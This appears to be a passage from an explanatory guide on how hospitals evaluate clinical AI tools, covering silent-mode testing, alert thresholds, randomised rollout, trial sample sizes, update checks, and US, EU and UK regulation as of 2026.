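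A hospital can't tell drift from success from accuracy alone. It also needs to know which flagged patients staff treated and what happened to similar patients when the model ran in silent mode. Comparing treated with untreated patients during live use is less reliable because staff choose whom to treat. Counting arrests among all 10,000 patients would show the fall from 380 to 280, which the accuracy figures leave out, but a general decline in arrests could also cause it.

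## Running a local evaluation and deciding whether to keep the tool

A hospital that switches a tool on everywhere at once has no patients left to compare with, so it has to plan its evaluation before the launch. Many hospitals evaluate their tools less thoroughly. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) cites figures showing that 61% of US hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias, but neither check shows whether patients did better.

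### Before anyone sees the output

The first step is to name the decision that the tool should change. "Whether the rapid response nurse visits this patient in the next half hour" is specific enough to test, but "improve sepsis care" is too vague. The project team should write down who makes the decision, what that person does now and what they would do after an alert. If nurses already visit every such patient, the alert can't change that decision, and the hospital doesn't need to buy the tool.

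Next, the hospital runs the tool in silent mode. A common rule of thumb is to continue until the data include at least 100 patients with the condition. A hospital with five sepsis cases a day reaches that number in three weeks, but one with two cases a week needs about a year and may do better to pool its data with similar hospitals. *AI as an intervention* recommends that silent trials also measure something closely linked to the outcome the hospital cares about. For a sepsis alert, this could be the share of correctly flagged patients who had not yet received antibiotics, since patients already receiving them have little to gain from the alert.

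After silent mode, the hospital can start using the tool, ask the vendor to tune the model, or stop the project. In the English chest X-ray service described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the team used the silent-mode results to choose the software's settings and prepare a DCB0160 safety case. This is a risk assessment that NHS organisations must keep for the health software they use.

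Silent mode also provides the numbers for setting the alert threshold. Suppose a hospital with five sepsis cases a day gets these results.

| Alert threshold | Alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Share of cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 4 | 80% |
| 30 | 20 | 3 | 60% |
| 40 | 10 | 2 | 40% |

The response team has four spare hours a day and needs 20 minutes per visit, so it can answer 12 alerts a day, which means setting the threshold at 40. A threshold of 30 would take another two hours and 40 minutes a day and find one more patient with sepsis. Managers can decide whether that is worth paying for. If they choose 30 without adding staff, the team will leave about eight alerts a day unanswered without anyone having decided which ones to skip.

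### Outcomes, harms and the order of introduction

Before the launch, the team chooses one patient outcome and one harm measure, and writes down how and when it will count them. If it tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result even if the tool has no effect. The team should count the outcome among all patients on the wards, because the tool can change who gets flagged or diagnosed.

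The hospital should choose a harm measure based on how the tool could cause harm. A sepsis alert leads to more antibiotics, so the hospital could count *Clostridioides difficile* infections, which rose in the SCREEN trial. Software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue could delay other patients, so the hospital could track the longest waits.

The hospital then introduces the tool to its wards in random order. Few hospitals can train every ward in the same week, so randomizing the order often adds little work. A hospital with 12 wards could draw lots and turn on alerts in two wards a month, with the tool in silent mode on the wards still waiting. Staff can then compare wards with and without alerts in the same months.

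Wards are the right unit to assign when one nurse looks after many patients. If the output concerns one patient and one reader, as with a mammogram, a computer can assign individual patients. In clinics, the hospital can assign clinicians, but it should do so separately at each site. Otherwise, chance can put most of one clinic's patients in the same group, as happened in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. If the tool has to go live everywhere on one day, the hospital can use a regression discontinuity analysis, which compares patients just above and just below the threshold.

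### Stopping rules and software updates

A tool is hard to withdraw once staff are used to it, so the hospital should decide beforehand what would make it withdraw or change the tool. It might return the tool to silent mode if reviewers find that an alert, or a missing one, contributed to a death. It might redesign or drop the tool if, after three months, staff are answering fewer than half of the alerts in time. A fixed end date also helps, because somebody then has to argue for keeping the tool.

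Testing the main outcome repeatedly during a study raises the chance of a false positive. If a team tests it ten times and stops at the first P value below 0.05, it has about a 19% chance of declaring an effect when there is none. For this reason, trial statisticians often require P below 0.001 at the early checks. A hospital can reasonably act on weaker evidence of harm, since it can switch a tool back on later.

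The decision also depends on how much money and staff time the tool takes to run. Ten alerts a day at 20 minutes each take about 1,200 hours of staff time a year. If the result is consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or no benefit, a hospital might join a larger study and meanwhile keep a tool that takes little money or time and shows no sign of harm. It should be less willing to keep one that takes 1,200 hours a year.

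The decision to keep the tool needs review after each software update, because the evaluation covered the old version. The safest approach is to run the new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks and have a clinician read the records of patients whom only one version flagged. If the vendor can't run both, the hospital can at least count alerts. If the old version produced ten a day, the hospital would expect 140 in two weeks, and chance alone would usually keep the count between about 117 and 163. A count outside that range needs an explanation, though a change in the patients could also cause it. Hospitals need notice of updates to make these checks, so the contract should require it.

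### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose a group of clinics wants to know whether a tool reduces treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the 5% significance level, the number of patients per group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With these rates, the part in square brackets is 0.0344 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is about 10,800.

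That would be enough if a computer assigned each patient separately. If it assigns clinicians instead, each patient adds less information, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. To adjust for this, statisticians multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.89, and each group needs about 20,400 patients. The whole trial would need nearly 41,000 patients and about 450 clinicians, both more than four times the numbers in the Kenyan trial.

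A hospital that treats 25,000 suitable patients a year would need about 20 months to reach 41,000, and even then it would probably have too few clinicians. At a correlation of 0.01, one clinician's patients can never count for more than 100 independent patients. If a hospital has 100 clinicians, the 50 in each group count for at most 5,000 independent patients, less than half of what each group needs, even if the trial runs for ten years. The correlation is a guess until someone measures it, though, and at 0.001 each group would need only about 11,800 patients. Hospitals can estimate the correlation from their own records during silent mode.

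One way around this is for several hospitals to share a trial. Ten hospitals with 45 clinicians each would be enough if they all used the same settings and counted the outcome in the same way. The trial would also show how much the effect varies between hospitals.

A staggered rollout also needs fewer clinicians, because comparing each clinician's work with and without the tool removes much of the variation between them. However, the result depends on how the analysis adjusts for time, as it did in SCREEN.

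The last option is to measure a process instead of a patient outcome. In the first Kenyan study, doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Detecting that difference takes about 610 patients per group before allowing for differences between clinicians. Prescribing habits usually differ between clinicians more than patients' outcomes do, so the correlation between patients of the same clinician might be 0.05, which raises the number to about 3,300 patients, or 37 clinicians, per group. A large hospital can manage that. But a process measure can stand in for an outcome only if other studies have shown that improving it helps patients. The evidence for earlier antibiotics is fairly good in septic shock and much weaker in milder sepsis. There is very little evidence that better-written notes help patients, and in Kenya notes improved without a clear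 fall in treatment failure.

### How RWJBarnabas changed its alert

Hospitals seldom publish what they changed or abandoned after testing a tool. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found plenty of advice on who should own a model and when to retire it, but little direct evidence of how organisations make these decisions.

RWJBarnabas Health is a better example of how to adjust a tool than of how a tool affects deaths, because the fall in deaths after it introduced the Epic Deterioration Index is hard to attribute to the index. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a committee from several professions began checking in February 2023 how often the alerts fired at the group's flagship hospital and whether they fired for the right patients. The committee found the index oversensitive, adjusted it and divided the scores into three levels: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59 and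 red from 60. It also decided to send red alerts, with the main reason for each, to the rapid response team instead of the patient's own doctor or nurse, who were already busy.

This covers the early steps of the procedure well. The group then launched the alerts in stages, but not in random order. A random order would have given it a comparison group for little extra money, although some hospitals were still moving to Epic's record system and could not have gone first. Six months after the full launch, before any results had been peer reviewed, the chief medical officer Andy Anderson told Becker's, "I don't see us ever going back." A hospital group that feels this way will find it hard to act on a disappointing result.

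### Does every tool need a randomised trial?

Supporters of trials can point to how badly other designs have misled people. In TRICORDER, the AI stethoscope looked effective among the patients GPs chose to examine but not in the randomised comparison. A health system with only the first result would have bought the device. Ineffective tools also do harm by taking up nurses' time and leading to unnecessary treatment. Health systems can also lose the chance to randomise, as England did when it put stroke software in every stroke centre before anyone ran a trial of it there.

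Randomised trials of clinical AI are feasible. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found 86 of them by 2024, and 81% had a positive main result. Most of those results concerned diagnostic performance, and teams may mainly run and publish trials of tools they expect to succeed. The 81% is therefore weak evidence about the tools hospitals buy without a trial.

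Opponents of a universal requirement reply that a trial can take longer than the product lasts. By the time the Kenyan trial and MASAI reported their main results, developers had already released newer versions of the software. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, Lawrence Tallon, head of the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, told a parliamentary inquiry that regulation assumes the long development times of medicines, while AI develops much faster. The sample sizes above strengthen this case, because if every version of every tool needed 41,000 patients, hospitals would test very few tools and patients would wait for the good ones.

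Much of the disagreement is about whether a trial result still applies when the tool is updated. If an alert helps because a nurse and a doctor stop to discuss the patient, a new version that flags the same patients slightly better should help at least as much, and a silent comparison of the two versions is enough. Regulators treat flu vaccines in a similar way, accepting new strains each year without new trials of whether the vaccine prevents illness. The argument is weaker for a language model that gives treatment advice, because a new version may give different advice and doctors may trust it more or less. Trials of such tools go out of date fastest, and accuracy tests are the poorest substitute for new ones.

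In September 2026 a national commission set up by the MHRA recommended staged authorisation, which falls between the two positions. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision until there was evidence that it was safe and worked (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). This would get tools to patients sooner, but it would produce good evidence of benefit only if hospitals adopted the tools in random order. Otherwise the results would have the same weaknesses as any before-and-after study.

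Palmieri and colleagues propose doing much of the evaluation once, centrally, because it makes little sense for thousands of hospitals to test the same product. They compare this to medical licensing, where a hospital relies on a state agency to judge whether a doctor is competent. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of clinicians and companies, proposed private testing laboratories, but the Trump administration opposes them out of concern that large vendors would control them. A central laboratory could test the software thoroughly and run shared trials, but each hospital would still need to run the tool in silent mode, because the same sepsis model gave very different results at different hospitals.

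A sensible rule is to require stronger evidence when a tool carries more risk or its mistakes are harder to notice. A tool that drafts routine notes needs a check of its errors and its effect on staff time. A tool that influences whether patients get treatment should be supported by at least one randomised trial of that kind of tool, and by a silent comparison for each later version.

### What regulators and accreditors require in late 2026

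None of the main regulators or accreditors requires every hospital AI tool to show that it improves patients' outcomes, so a tool's legal status is weak evidence that it helps.

**United States.** Whether the FDA requires any evidence depends first on whether the software counts as a medical device. The agency replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support on 6 January 2026. Software must meet four criteria not to count as a device. One is that it does not analyse medical images or signals, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so image readers remain devices. Another, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Makers of tools that meet all four don't have to send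 the FDA any evidence. The exemption assumes that clinicians will check the advice, and the experiments with planted errors give good reason to doubt that they always do.

Most manufacturers of AI that counts as a device need to show only that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which rarely requires a trial of patients' outcomes. The FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after it revised the decision-support guidance, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on testing devices that use generative AI before sale and monitoring them afterwards. The paper creates no new duty. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it has received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

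**European Union.** EU device law already requires a clinical evaluation for medical devices that contain AI. The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*. A vendor that advertises compliance with the AI Act in 2026 is describing preparation for duties that don't yet apply to its device. Machinery is exempt from direct application of the Act but medical devices are not, so device manufacturers will probably have to follow both sets of rules, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional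 deal announced*. The European Commission may still limit the overlap where device law already has similar requirements.

The UK government accepted all 44 of the national commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, but they are not yet rules. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the MHRA was due to publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026, and a full timetable by spring 2027. For now, many AI tool makers place their own products in Class I, the lowest-risk class, and register them without an outside assessment. Tools that only transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review aren't regulated as devices, according to HTN.

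The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets a higher standard because it advises the NHS on what is worth using. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (Unwin, Njoroge and colleagues) describes how NICE judges tools on clinical and cost effectiveness, with one route for early use while evidence is still being collected and another for routine use. Vendors can sell a tool without NICE's approval, so a hospital should ask whether NICE has assessed it and by which route.

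The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, issued guidance with CHAI on 17 September 2025, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. Under the guidance, hospitals should test tools on local data before using them, then monitor accuracy and bias, more often for tools that are closer to patient care. As of January 2026 the Joint Commission had not made this a condition of accreditation, but Palmieri and colleagues expect courts to consider the guidance when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care. They also point out that nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many of them lack the staff to comply.

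After issuing the guidance, the Joint Commission added a voluntary certificate for organisations that use AI responsibly. The certificate does not cover individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certified hospital has shown that it has a system for checking its tools, but a reader still needs to see what the checks found.
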